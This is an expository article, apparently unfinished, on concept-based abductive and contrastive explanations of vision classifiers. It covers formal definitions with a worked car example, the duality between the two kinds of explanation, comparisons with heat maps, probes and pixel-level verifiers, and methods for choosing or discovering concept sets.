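# Concept-based abductive and contrastive explanations of vision models

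## What it means to explain a vision model through concepts

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "ship", "truck" or "deer". Most classifiers in use are neural networks, which compute the answer using millions of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reason for a decision directly from those numbers. A concept-based explanation gives the reason in terms of concepts, which are properties a person can name, such as wheels, fur, sea or a forest in the background. It can be abductive, giving a smallest set of concepts that sufficed for the decision, or contrastive, giving a smallest set whose removal would change it. Researchers had long computed such sets for pixels and other raw inputs. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) extended them to concepts.

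*Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept broadly as anything people can describe in natural language, such as "ear", "fluffy" or "fluffy ear". A concept can describe a whole scene ("sunny"), an object, part of an object, a material or a colour, and it need not be one of the classes the network can return.

### Encoder, head and embedding

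A classifier of this kind works in two stages. The encoder turns the pixels into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image, and the head turns the embedding into a class. The embedding has 512 numbers in the ResNet18 network and 4,096 in VGG19. Often the head just computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each class, using a separate set of weights for each, and picks the class with the highest sum. Canizales and colleagues compute concept explanations by altering the embedding and running the head again, without changing the image or the encoder.

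Much of this work also relies on CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, trained to place pictures and their captions close together in a shared space. One can therefore embed a photograph and the words "a photo of a ship" as lists of numbers and compare their directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. CLIP can classify a picture by itself, by returning the class whose name is closest to the picture. It can also represent "sea" or "freight" without anyone having to label pictures of either, and a linear map can carry embeddings from another network into CLIP's space and back.

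### Where the evidence lies, and what it is

When a classifier labels a photograph of a cargo ship "ship", the most familiar way to explain the label is a heat map, which colours each part of the picture by its importance score. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes the main techniques. Class activation mapping (CAM) uses activation maps from late in the network to mark the regions that separate one class from another. Grad-CAM adds gradients to extend CAM to more kinds of network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes relevance scores backwards from the output, layer by layer. For the ship photograph, such a map might highlight the hull and the band of water under it.

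The viewer still has to guess what mattered about that band. It could be the water, the colour blue or the long horizontal edge. *xAI-CV* (2025) gives the example of a bird, where a bright patch on the map does not show whether the network picked up "bird beak" or just "bright area". *Cluster Paths* (2025) compares heat maps of portraits from four methods. They mostly marked the hair on two pictures that a network classified correctly, and marked the eyes, nose and mouth on two that it got wrong, which shows where the problem was but not what it was.

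Canizales and colleagues report the contrastive set {sea, freight} for ship photographs. If both concepts are erased from the embedding and all the others are kept, the model no longer predicts "ship". The set names the evidence but doesn't show where it is in the image. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) provides both by drawing a separate heat map for each named concept, such as "pointy ears".

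A worse problem is that some heat maps hardly depend on what the model has learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and laid a translucent watermark over some of them. In one version of the data, the watermark covered 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so that a network could use it as a shortcut. In another it covered half of each, and a third had no watermark. Networks trained on the first version did use the shortcut. Their AUROC, a measure of how well a model separates two classes (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing), fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer tracked the class.

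A heat map that reflected the model would mark the watermark strongly for these networks and weakly for the rest. All five methods marked it strongly for every network, including those trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test picture accounted for more than 45% of the variation in the importance scores, while its role in training accounted for at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the model. The five methods included LRP, with the settings that had made it famous for exposing a watermark shortcut. They did not include Grad-CAM, so the finding does not cover every heat map method.

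Concept explanations are limited because they describe the embedding and not the picture. Canizales and colleagues used an image generator to remove the sea and the freight from ship photographs, and made similar edits to pictures of deer, cars and frogs. Of the edited pictures, 96% kept their class, although erasing the same concepts from the embedding had changed it. The removed concepts were still positively present in the edited pictures' embeddings. Canizales and colleagues infer that encoders fill in concepts from context, such as water from a ship's hull. The direction labelled "sea" may also partly stand for ships in general, since the two often occur together, and the experiment does not separate these readings. On either reading, {sea, freight} describes the network's internal representation and does not imply that a ship photographed out of the water would lose its label.

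### Concepts as directions

To erase "sea" from an embedding, one must know where in the embedding it sits. The usual answer is that each concept corresponds to a direction. An embedding of 512 numbers is a point in a space with 512 axes, and moving the point along the direction for "sea" is supposed to give the image more of the sea and otherwise leave it as it was. That direction is the concept vector, *c*. Canizales and colleagues measure the strength of the concept in an embedding *z* as

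strength = cos(*z*, *c*) = (*z* · *c*) / (‖*z*‖ ‖*c*‖),

which is positive when the embedding points along the vector, zero when the two are at right angles and negative when the embedding points away. Erasure changes *z* so that the strength becomes zero.

The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that networks represent concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which networks represent every feature they use as a direction, from a weak version, in which they represent some features that way. The strong version has known counterexamples. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the survey also lists handwritten digits in the vision encoder DINOv2. The weak version is harder to refute but less useful, because evidence for one concept in one network does not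 carry over to other concepts or networks. Much of the literature assumes the hypothesis to justify a method, and work on concept explanations generally does the same.

In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) directly tested whether 46 vision encoders represent concepts as directions. They paired images of one kind that differed in a single concept, such as handwritten 2s with the most similar handwritten 3s, and subtracted one embedding from the other. If the concept is a direction, these differences should all point roughly the same way. Within one kind of image, the differences did so more than expected by chance in 99.1% of tests. But the direction found in one kind of image also fitted another kind, such as hands holding up two or three fingers, in only 52.2% of tests.

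Results varied widely around the average. The step from "dog" to "horse" carried over between photographs, sketches and other styles in 99.3% of tests, but the step from "dry" to "wet" did so in only 18.3%. Success also depended on the encoder. For the step from two to three, a network trained only on class labels failed in 8 of 12 pairings of image kinds, while CLIP failed in none. Even for CLIP the agreement was loose, with average cosines of 0.51 to 0.74 within one kind of image and 0.08 to 0.29 between kinds. A concept vector is therefore a reasonable tool for objects in CLIP's space, but a doubtful one for an abstract property that looks different in every picture.

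### Readable, sensitive, used

Suppose "sea" has a direction in the ship's embedding. Three claims about the concept are easy to confuse: that one can read it from the embedding, that the model's output is sensitive to it, and that the model's decision depended on it. Only the third explains why the model predicted this class.

Researchers test whether a concept is readable by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts from embeddings whether the concept is present. High accuracy shows that the information is there, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that it does not show that the model depends on it. For example, a ResNet18 classifier with ten classes computes its scores as ten weighted sums of the same 512 numbers. The scores can respond to movement along at most ten independent directions, so the embedding can move along at least 502 others without changing any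 score. A probe might detect a concept along those directions with perfect accuracy even though the decision could not have depended on it.

Probe accuracy is weak evidence even that a concept can be read from a model's activations. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a probe to detect a concept such as "horse", collected horse-free pictures that it mistook for horses, and trained a second probe with those mistakes as its only positive examples. Over 148 concepts, these second probes recognised the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. Much of what an ordinary probe detects is evidently whatever tends to appear alongside the concept.

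TCAV, an influential method from 2018, measures sensitivity by estimating how a class's score responds when a concept's strength changes slightly. Canizales and colleagues object that this cannot show that the concept was necessary or sufficient. If "ship" leads the runner-up by five points and erasing "sea" lowers its score by one, the score is sensitive to "sea" but the class stays the same. Similarly, erasing either concept in the set {sea, freight} alone leaves the class at "ship", because the set is minimal. The class changes only when both are erased, which no method that scores concepts one at a time can express.

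To show that a network depends on a concept, one has to change the concept, hold the rest fixed and see whether the output changes. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026), a study of networks that recognise individual animals, calls this the stronger test for the same reason. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show that what a probe can read from a network can differ from what the network uses. They trained a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and keeps a running list of numbers for each, to count black shapes on a grid. Then they copied a patch's numbers from the run on one image into the run on another and checked whether the count changed. In the last layers, a probe could read the count from an object's patch with over 90% accuracy, yet copying the patch had no effect. In the middle layers, probes read the count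 poorly from such patches, but copying one could flip the answer from 1 to 2. The experiment used one network on a toy task, so it shows that this mismatch exists but not how common it is.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar gap in a language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using a probe that distinguishes true from false statements. Removing internal features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. A concept that is both readable and sensitive is therefore a good candidate for a concept the model uses, but confirming this required removing the features.

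### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes, and plausible if it looks sensible to people. The watermark heat maps show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. An engineer who sees the watermark highlighted on a picture of a dog will readily believe that the network has learned a shortcut, but this is false for the networks trained on balanced or unmarked pictures.

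Concepts that seem unrelated to a class can also form part of a valid explanation. For a VGG19 classifier, the most frequent abductive explanation of correctly labelled cats was the single concept "milk". In 57% of the cat pictures that Canizales and colleagues examined, keeping "milk" and erasing every other concept on their list preserved the class. For CLIP, {boat, sausage, wreck, sea} was among the five explanations that covered the most ship pictures. The set is minimal, so the explanation fails without "sausage", even though that concept looks like an error. Such sets have passed a test, so looking odd is not a good reason to reject them.

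The test shows that the direction labelled "milk" mattered to the head's output, but it does not establish that the direction represents milk. This is a pressing concern for VGG19, because translating its embeddings into CLIP's space and back degraded them noticeably more than it did ResNet18's.

### Who needs such explanations, and how to make one

People who debug models need to know which features a network relies on. Clark and colleagues cite medical networks that used chest tubes and radiographic markers instead of signs of disease. A radiologist who learned that a diagnosis depended on "chest tube" could reject it at once, whereas a heatmap highlighting the chest would look reassuring. Specialists' guidelines for assessing melanoma and knee arthritis also provide ready-made lists of concepts. In aviation, an engineer assessing a runway detector would want to know whether it responds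 to the runway's markings or the nearby grass.

Producing such an explanation, and deciding whether to believe it, involves the following steps:

1. State the question, by defining exactly when a set of concepts suffices for a decision and when its removal changes it.
2. Choose the concept set, the fixed list from which explanations may draw. If "sea" is not on the list, no explanation can mention it.
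3. Find a vector for each concept in the network's embedding space.
4. Erase chosen concepts from an embedding while disturbing the others as little as possible.
5. Search for the smallest sets that preserve or change the class.
6. Summarise the results over a behaviour, meaning a group of images that the model treats alike, such as all the trucks it mistakes for cars.
7. Test whether the explanation is faithful.

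## Defining which concepts suffice and which would change the answer

The formal definitions come from work on classifiers whose inputs are separate features, such as the entries on a loan application or the pixels of an image. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) looked for the features that were enough to determine a prediction, in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) added the features one would have to change to get a different prediction, in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. The concept-based versions keep the logic of both definitions but replace features with concepts.

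### Definitions over input features

Let *M* be a classifier, *v* an input with features *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ, and *k* = *M*(*v*) the predicted class. A set *X* of features is a weak abductive explanation if fixing those features at their values in *v* guarantees the class *k*, whatever values the other features take:

for every input *x*: if *x*ⱼ = *v*ⱼ for all *j* in *X*, then *M*(*x*) = *k*.

The set of all features always meets this condition, so the weak definition allows explanations that include unnecessary features. An abductive explanation is a weak one that is also subset-minimal, meaning that none of its proper subsets meets the condition.

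A set *X* is a weak contrastive explanation if changing only the features in *X* can change the class:

there is an input *x* such that *x*ⱼ = *v*ⱼ for all *j* outside *X*, and *M*(*x*) ≠ *k*.

A contrastive explanation is likewise a subset-minimal weakly contrastive set. A single example is enough to prove that a set is weakly contrastive, but proving that a set is weakly abductive takes an argument that covers every possible input.

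The 2020 paper illustrates both with a small decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip a text. The tree predicts "skip" for every long text. It predicts "read" for every short text unless the text follows up an old thread and the user does not know the author. For a short text by a known author in a new thread, the tree predicts "read". {short, new thread} is an abductive explanation because changing the author or the place of reading cannot alter this prediction. {length} is a contrastive explanation because making the text long is alone enough to change the prediction to "skip".

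The word "abductive" comes from logic, where abduction means reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would account for it. A doctor who sees a rash and suspects measles reasons abductively. The formal task is to choose, from a stock of possible hypotheses, a small set that is consistent with a background theory and, together with it, entails the observation. Ignatiev and colleagues use the network, written as a system of constraints, as the background theory. The hypotheses are statements such as "pixel 12 is black", and the observation is the prediction. The doctor may be wrong about measles, but here the prediction follows with certainty from the network and the fixed features. Other researchers call the same sets prime implicants or sufficient reasons. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, summarizes the difference by saying that abductive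 explanations answer "Why?" and contrastive ones "Why not?".

A subset-minimal explanation can be larger than the smallest one. The same prediction can have one abductive explanation with a single feature and another with five, as long as the five don't include that single feature. Finding the smallest set is computationally much harder, and that set is often only slightly smaller than a subset-minimal one. On a breast-cancer dataset with nine features, the subset-minimal sets in the 2018 paper averaged 5.2 features and the smallest sets averaged 4.9.

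### From features to concepts

Canizales and colleagues apply the same definitions to the head of the network. Let *z* be the embedding of an image and let the concept set contain *n* concepts. A vector *b* of *n* ones and zeros records what happens to each of them: *b*ⱼ = 1 keeps concept *j*, and *b*ⱼ = 0 erases it. Write erase(*z*, *b*) for the embedding that results. A set *X* of concepts is a weak abductive explanation if

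for every *b* with *b*ⱼ = 1 for all *j* in *X*: head(erase(*z*, *b*)) = *k*,

and a weak contrastive explanation if

there is a *b* with *b*ⱼ = 1 for all *j* outside *X* such that head(erase(*z*, *b*)) ≠ *k*.

As before, a contrastive explanation is a weak contrastive explanation that is also subset-minimal. Every concept in the set must therefore be removed to change the answer, as with {sea, freight} for the ship photographs.

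Checking the abductive condition exactly as defined takes a lot of computation. Canizales and colleagues used 300 concepts for ResNet18, so testing whether one concept suffices would mean trying 2²⁹⁹ vectors. They reduce each check to a single run of the head by assuming monotonicity, which means that restoring an erased concept never changes the original prediction to a different one.

Keeping a concept leaves its strength unchanged, even if it is negative, while erasing a concept with negative strength raises it to zero. "Kept" and "erased" therefore don't quite mean "present" and "absent", so Canizales and colleagues attach a sign to each concept in an explanation. One of their contrastive sets for ship photographs is {bay (+), countryside (−)}. Changing the class requires both removing the bay and stopping the embedding from pointing away from countryside. Without the signs, a reader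 would probably take this set to mean that the model detected countryside in the picture.

### An example with three concepts

Suppose the concept set contains only wheels, road and windows, and the model predicts "car" whenever

4·wheels + 2·road + 2·windows − 3 > 0,

where each concept counts as 1 if kept and 0 if erased. In the original image all three are present. There are eight ways to keep or erase them:

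| Concepts kept | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| wheels, road, windows | 5 | car |
| wheels, road | 3 | car |
| wheels, windows | 3 | car |
| road, windows | 1 | car |
| wheels | 1 | car |
| road | −1 | not car |
| windows | −1 | not car |
| none | −3 | not car |

Every row that includes wheels gives "car", so {wheels} is weakly abductive. It is also minimal, since keeping no concepts gives "not car". The set {road, windows} is minimal too, because it suffices but neither road nor windows does alone. The set {wheels, road} also preserves the class, but it is not minimal because it contains {wheels}. The abductive explanations are therefore {wheels} and {road, windows}.

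The class changes if the score falls to zero or below. Erasing wheels and road leaves only windows, and erasing wheels and windows leaves only road. Both give a score of −1. Erasing road and windows does not change the class. The contrastive explanations are therefore {wheels, road} and {wheels, windows}.

A method that erases one concept at a time would find no cause here, even though the prediction depends only on wheels, road, and windows. The score is 1 without wheels, 3 without road, and 3 without windows, so whichever concept is erased, the other two are enough for the model to predict "car". A method that measures sensitivity, as TCAV does, would do somewhat better, because it would rank wheels first, with a weight of 4 against 2 for each of the others. But the ranking does not show that road and windows can replace wheels only together.

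### How the two kinds of explanation determine each other

A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. In 2020, Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the abductive explanations of a prediction are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. They built on Raymond Reiter's 1987 result about diagnosing faulty systems.

In the car example, the contrastive explanations are {wheels, road} and {wheels, windows}. One can hit both by picking wheels alone or by picking road and windows, which gives the two abductive explanations, {wheels} and {road, windows}. Conversely, any set that hits both abductive explanations must contain wheels and at least one of road and windows, which gives back the two contrastive explanations.

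A set of concepts suffices exactly when it includes at least one concept from every contrastive set. If the kept concepts include none from some contrastive set, erasing that whole set changes the class while leaving the kept concepts untouched, so they do not suffice. Conversely, if the kept concepts do not suffice, erasing some of the other concepts changes the class, and those erased concepts contain a contrastive set with no kept concept in it. The argument works equally well for pixels and for concepts, but it requires that a change to any other class count as a contrast, so it fails for contrasts with one named class.

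Duality helps check whether a list of explanations is complete. In the reading example, Ignatiev and colleagues inspect the tree and give {short, new thread} as the only abductive explanation. But besides {length}, there is a second contrastive explanation, {thread, author}, because moving the text to an old thread and making its author unknown also turns "read" into "skip". The minimal hitting sets of {length} and {thread, author} are {length, thread} and {length, author}. So {short, known author} must be an abductive explanation too, and the tree confirms it, since it predicts "read" for every short text by a known author. Since inspection missed an explanation in a tree with four features, it is not going to find them all in a network with hundreds of concepts.

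A concept is necessary by itself if erasing it alone changes the class, which makes it a contrastive explanation on its own. By duality, these are exactly the concepts that belong to every abductive explanation. The car has no such concept, since wheels is missing from {road, windows}. If the constant in the formula were −5 instead of −3, erasing wheels would bring the score to −1, so {wheels} would be a contrastive explanation. The abductive explanations would then be {wheels, road} and {wheels, windows}, which both contain wheels.

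Contrastive sets with a single member can be very informative. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real handwritten digits from digits made by an image generator. For a real 6, many of the single-pixel contrastive sets lay at the edge of the picture, and changing any one of those pixels was enough to change the classifier's answer. The generator sometimes left grey pixels at the edge, which real digits rarely have, and the classifier had learned to use this flaw. Two standard importance methods had also highlighted edge pixels, but did not show why they mattered.

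### What the guarantee covers

A concept-based abductive explanation is a guarantee about a limited set of embeddings, each of which is the embedding of a single image with some concepts erased. With *n* concepts there are at most 2ⁿ such embeddings, so at most eight in the car example. If {wheels} is an abductive explanation for one photograph of a car, that doesn't guarantee it is one for another, where the wheels may be weaker or something else may count against the label.

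The guarantee also doesn't cover adding concepts. In the definition over input features, the unfixed features may take any value, including values that favour another class, but in the concept version, the other concepts can only stay as they are or drop to zero. Suppose the head also subtracted 6 points for "sea", which the car photograph does not contain. Adding the sea would lower the score from 5 to −1, but {wheels} would remain a valid explanation because no erasure can add the sea. The definition also doesn't cover partial changes, such as reducing the wheel strength by 50%.

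Anything the concept set fails to capture stays in the embedding, whichever concepts are erased. The constant −3 in the formula represents this remainder in the car example. If it were +1, the model would still predict "car" with all three concepts erased, so the empty set would be the only abductive explanation and there would be no contrastive one. An empty explanation like this means that the evidence lies outside the list, so it makes sense to look for missing concepts.

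Finally, the definitions assume that erasing one concept leaves the others unchanged, but real erasure methods only partly achieve this. Some alter the embedding even when no concept is erased, which can change the prediction. When it does, even the full concept set does not count as sufficient. Canizales and colleagues excluded images where this happened with any of the erasure methods they compared, so their results cover only images where the definitions make sense.

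### Why pixel-level explanations are costly and hard to read

The original definitions can be applied directly to an image by treating every pixel as a feature. The guarantee then applies to the image itself, which is more than the concept version offers. The usual procedure starts with all pixels fixed and tries to free them one at a time. Each time, a program called a verifier either proves that no values of the freed pixels can change the class or finds values that do. If the proof succeeds, the pixel stays free. Otherwise, it is fixed again and added to the explanation.

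Each of these proofs requires solving a problem that is NP-complete for networks made of piecewise-linear parts, which include most image classifiers. Current verifiers can take exponential time in the worst case. The procedure also needs one proof per pixel. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) gives this as the reason the running time of VeriX, a leading tool of this type, grows with image size.

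In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues tested tiny networks, with 15 or 20 neurons in one hidden layer, that told apart two handwritten digits. An explanation took about 53 seconds on average and kept 64% of the 784 pixels. The procedure went through the pixels from the top left to the bottom right, so it dropped the top of the picture from the explanation and kept the bottom. They conceded that the result, though logically correct, gave no reasonable hint of why the image got its label. Trying the pixels in another order, such as from the edges inwards, produced different but equally valid sets.

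In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) made the problem easier by letting each free pixel move only a small distance from its original value. They also tried the least influential pixels first. With a limit of 5% of the brightness range, explanations of handwritten digits averaged 181 pixels and took 175 seconds. For traffic signs, with a limit of 0.5%, they averaged 357 pixels and took 854 seconds. The guarantee then covers only changes within the limit, which is awkward to choose. For one picture of a zero, a limit of 1% made every pixel irrelevant, because no change that small could alter the class.

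These explanations were still difficult to read. For handwritten digits, many of the pixels were scattered over the black background. They were included because the network relied on the absence of white in those places to rule out other digits, but a reader would have to work out that reason for each pixel. Naming a concept such as "closed loop" could have spared the reader that work.

Later work has made the computation faster, but it is still slow. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) merges neurons that behave alike into a smaller network, built so that any set sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. If a proof fails on the small network, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. This cut the time by 36% to 56%, but an explanation still took about 2 minutes for a handwritten digit, 20 minutes for a small colour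 photograph and almost 3 hours for a traffic sign.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels at once. Two pixels can be irrelevant one at a time but critical together, like the wheels and road in the car example, so testing pixels separately and freeing all that pass is unsafe. FAME instead computes an upper bound on how much a whole group of pixels could affect the prediction, and frees the group if the bound is low enough. On one traffic-sign network it took 7.4 seconds, compared with 185 for an improved version of VeriX, and its explanations were slightly smaller. On a small residual network for 32 × 32 colour photographs, exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME finished in about 32 minutes, but its explanation kept more than half of the 1,024 pixels.

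The largest of these tests is in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025), which explains a network with 17 million parameters. The standard method took about 4 hours for a handwritten digit and 7 for a colour photograph. The digit explanations averaged 452 of 784 pixels, and every one of these pixels was included because the verifier ran out of time on it, not because it was proved necessary. De Palma and colleagues propose a relaxed definition that separates pixels proved irrelevant, pixels whose change demonstrably flips the class, and undecided pixels. On the same network, the relaxed method took between one and two hours and identified about 207 pixels per digit that altered the class when changed together with pixels already freed. These figures are rough because they are averages over three images per dataset.

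The concept version avoids most of this computation because it solves an easier problem. A few hundred concepts replace a thousand or more pixels, and each concept is either kept or erased instead of varying over a continuous range. Under monotonicity, one run of the head settles each check, so the method needs no verifier. However, it provides no proof about the picture itself.

### Sufficient with high probability

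One way to get smaller explanations is to replace "for every" in the definition with "for most". A probabilistic abductive explanation is a minimal set *X* for which

Pr( *M*(*x*) = *k*, given that *x*ⱼ = *v*ⱼ for all *j* in *X* ) ≥ δ,

where δ is a threshold such as 0.95. Marques-Silva describes this as trading rigour for size.

In the car example, suppose we keep road and toss a coin for each of the other two concepts to decide whether to keep it. The model predicts "car" in three of the four cases. At a threshold of 0.75, {road} is therefore sufficient, and so is {windows}, although neither is sufficient under the strict definition. At a threshold of 0.6, even the empty set is sufficient, because five of the eight rows in the table are "car". If we instead kept each of the other concepts with probability 0.1, keeping road would preserve the class in only 19% of cases. A probabilistic explanation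 is thus hard to interpret without both the threshold and the distribution.

Necessity can be graded in the same way, by measuring how often the model stops predicting the class when one concept is erased and the others are erased at random. If each of the others has a 50% chance of being erased, the model fails to predict "car" in 75% of cases without wheels and in 50% without road. This shows that wheels matter, which erasing wheels alone would not reveal at all.

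Some popular tools look for sets that are nearly sufficient under random sampling. The best known is Anchors, which picks out segments of an image. Bassan and colleagues checked its explanations with a verifier and found that 25% were strictly sufficient for handwritten digits, 17% for traffic signs and 3% for colour photographs. Anchors does not aim for strict sufficiency, so these results don't show that it fails at its own task, but a user who assumes that the segments it picks guarantee the model's answer will usually be wrong.

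Wu and colleagues tested the same tool without a verifier by overlaying other images on the parts outside each explanation. Only 37 of 100 explanations for digits and 15 of 100 for traffic signs preserved the class under all 1,000 overlays per image. A strict guarantee matters in some settings. Marques-Silva mentions an informal explanation of a loan decision that fitted both an approved and a declined application, which makes it useless to the applicant.

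### Causal definitions

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) starts from the theory of actual causality developed by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. In the version it uses, a set of facts *X* is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold. First, both *X* and the outcome occurred. Second, the outcome would not have occurred under some other setting of *X*, possibly with certain other variables held at their actual values. Third, no smaller set meets the second condition.

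If erasure is the only alternative setting, the actual causes of "car" are {wheels, road} and {wheels, windows}, the same as the contrastive explanations. Halpern counts each part of a cause as a cause, so wheels, road and windows are all causes of the prediction, even though none of them is necessary by itself. Erasing concepts one at a time would give the less sensible result that none of them is a cause.

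For images, Kelly and Chockler mask pixels by replacing them with a fixed value such as black. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the class the same when all the others are masked. A necessary explanation is a minimal set of pixels that changes the class when only those pixels are masked. Each check takes one run of the network, and the method needs no access to the network's internals. Their approximate algorithms took about 6 seconds per image on ResNet50, a much larger network than those in most of the verification experiments.

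The speed comes from testing sufficiency against a single background. In one photograph, a small set of pixels was enough for the network to predict "ladybug" with all other pixels masked. When Kelly and Chockler restored a few more pixels from the same photograph, the network predicted "eft", a young newt. The set was sufficient under the causal definition but would not be under the abductive one, which requires the prediction to hold for every setting of the other pixels. Kelly and Chockler prove that causal and abductive explanations are equivalent, but the equivalence depends on including all the contexts that the abductive definition covers.

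In practice, Canizales and colleagues test a set of concepts by keeping it, erasing all the others and running the head once. The causal check has the same form but uses masking instead of erasure. If monotonicity fails for an image, a set they report as abductive may be sufficient only when all the other concepts are erased.

Kelly and Chockler also take the network's confidence into account, which the definitions so far do not. In the car example, keeping only the wheels preserves the class but lowers the score from 5 to 1. In a more extreme case, ResNet50 labelled a photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6, and a small set of pixels was enough to produce the same label, but with a confidence of 0.04. Few people would accept that set as the reason for the original decision.

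Their remedy is the δ-complete explanation, a set that is both sufficient and necessary and that reaches a minimum confidence δ. For the washbasin, one such set had a confidence of 0.76, and masking it changed the prediction to "toilet seat". Matching the original confidence exactly required 82% of the image. Without the confidence threshold, the minimal sufficient and necessary sets for the car are {wheels, road} and {wheels, windows}. Keeping only one of these pairs gives "car" with a score of 3, and erasing either pair removes the label.

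## Choosing the set of concepts

In the car example, the concept set was wheels, road and windows. For a real network, someone has to choose the set before the search can start, and a poor choice distorts even the explanations that the set allows. Suppose the car's set had left out road. The search could then never erase the road, so its 2 points would always count, and windows alone would be enough for "car". The explanation {road, windows} would shrink to {windows}, and a reader would not learn that the windows suffice only when the road is also present.

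Canizales and colleagues describe the content and size of an ideal concept set as an open problem. People can list concepts in advance, drawing on labelled datasets, experts, language models or common words, or they can extract concepts from the network's activations and name them afterwards.

### Lists written in advance

The oldest source of concepts is a dataset in which people have marked the concepts in each picture. Broden, the most widely used, combines four datasets and has labels for more than 1,190 objects, parts, colours, scenes and textures. Researchers can use these labels to learn a concept vector from some pictures and check on others whether it detects the concept. Labelling is expensive, so few such datasets exist, and the choice of dataset affects the explanation.

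Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same scene classifier twice in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, using two parts of Broden, ADE20k and Pascal. They first fitted a formula that predicts the classifier's output from the labelled concepts. For "hockey arena", the leading concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. They then used NetDissect, which labels single neurons with concepts. The two datasets gave very different labels to 60 of 123 neurons, such as "pool table" from one and "horse" from the other.

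The concept vectors also differed between datasets. For 32 concepts that appear in both, the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine below 0.1, so erasing one would leave the other almost unchanged, even though most of the vectors detected their concept reasonably well. The network was the same throughout, so the differences came from the pictures. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's, and "dog" was a leading concept for cornfields only with Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using pictures that resemble the network's training data. Later methods that take concept vectors from CLIP's text encoder need no labelled pictures, which removes this source of variation, though a dataset may still influence which concepts are chosen.

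Specialists' guidelines are a second source of concepts. Their terms are relevant to the task and already familiar to their readers. However, they describe how people should decide, and a network may decide differently. For example, some networks have used chest tubes as a shortcut when classifying chest X-rays, but specialists would have no reason to list these tubes in a guideline for reading the images.

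Language models can write a list of concepts for any set of classes within minutes, but some of those concepts may not be visible in a photograph. Alongside visual concepts such as "black-and-white striped fur" for badgers, *Language in a Bottle* (2022) lists "heaviest living species of bovid" for water buffalo. For photographs of skin lesions, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, 2026) found "warm to the touch" and "medical report" on such lists. A list generated from class names also reflects what people write about each class, so it is likely to miss accidental features of the training pictures, such as a watermark.

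A long list of common words is less tailored, but it can produce explanations with concepts that nobody would have chosen by hand. For example, "sausage" appeared in one of Canizales and colleagues' explanations for ships because their list started from everyday vocabulary.

### Concepts extracted from activations

Discovery methods look for recurring patterns in the network's activations. ACE, an early example from 2019, cuts pictures of one class into segments, resizes each segment and fills the area around it with a fixed value. It then runs the segments through the network and groups those with similar activations into candidate concepts. Fel, Picard and colleagues point out in *CRAFT* (2023) that the artificial filling can bias the activations, that discarding odd groups may lose information, and that each segment can belong to only one group even if it shows both grass and fur.

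CRAFT avoids the filling by using rectangular crops, and it lets a crop contain several concepts. It works as follows:

1. Collect the images that the network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong. Using only correct predictions would hide the model's failures.
2. Cut random crops from them, resize the crops and run them through the network up to a chosen layer.
3. Stack the activations into a matrix *A*, with one row per crop.
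4. Find two smaller matrices *U* and *W*, with no negative entries, that make ‖*A* − *UW*ᵀ‖² as small as possible.
5. For each concept, look at the crops with the highest values in *U* and decide what they have in common.

Each column of *W* is a concept vector, and each row of *U* gives the amount of each concept in one crop. Suppose the activations have three numbers and the method finds the vectors (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). A crop with activations (4, 3, 3) is twice the first concept plus once the second. Because no entry is negative, concepts cannot cancel each other out, which tends to produce recognisable parts. To analyse a new image, the method keeps *W* fixed and solves for the amount of each concept.

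The method needs activations that are never negative. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the activations that follow it meet this requirement. CLIP's embeddings can be negative, so they require a modified version of the method.

The main advantage of discovery is that it can find concepts nobody would think to list. A ResNet50 network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel", and CRAFT traced this to two concepts that looked like dirt and ski pants. People clearing snow with shovels often wear ski pants, and the network had apparently treated the spacesuit as ski pants. If the image crops for a concept have nothing obvious in common, CRAFT can factorise them again at an earlier layer to split the concept into simpler ones.

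### Sparse autoencoders

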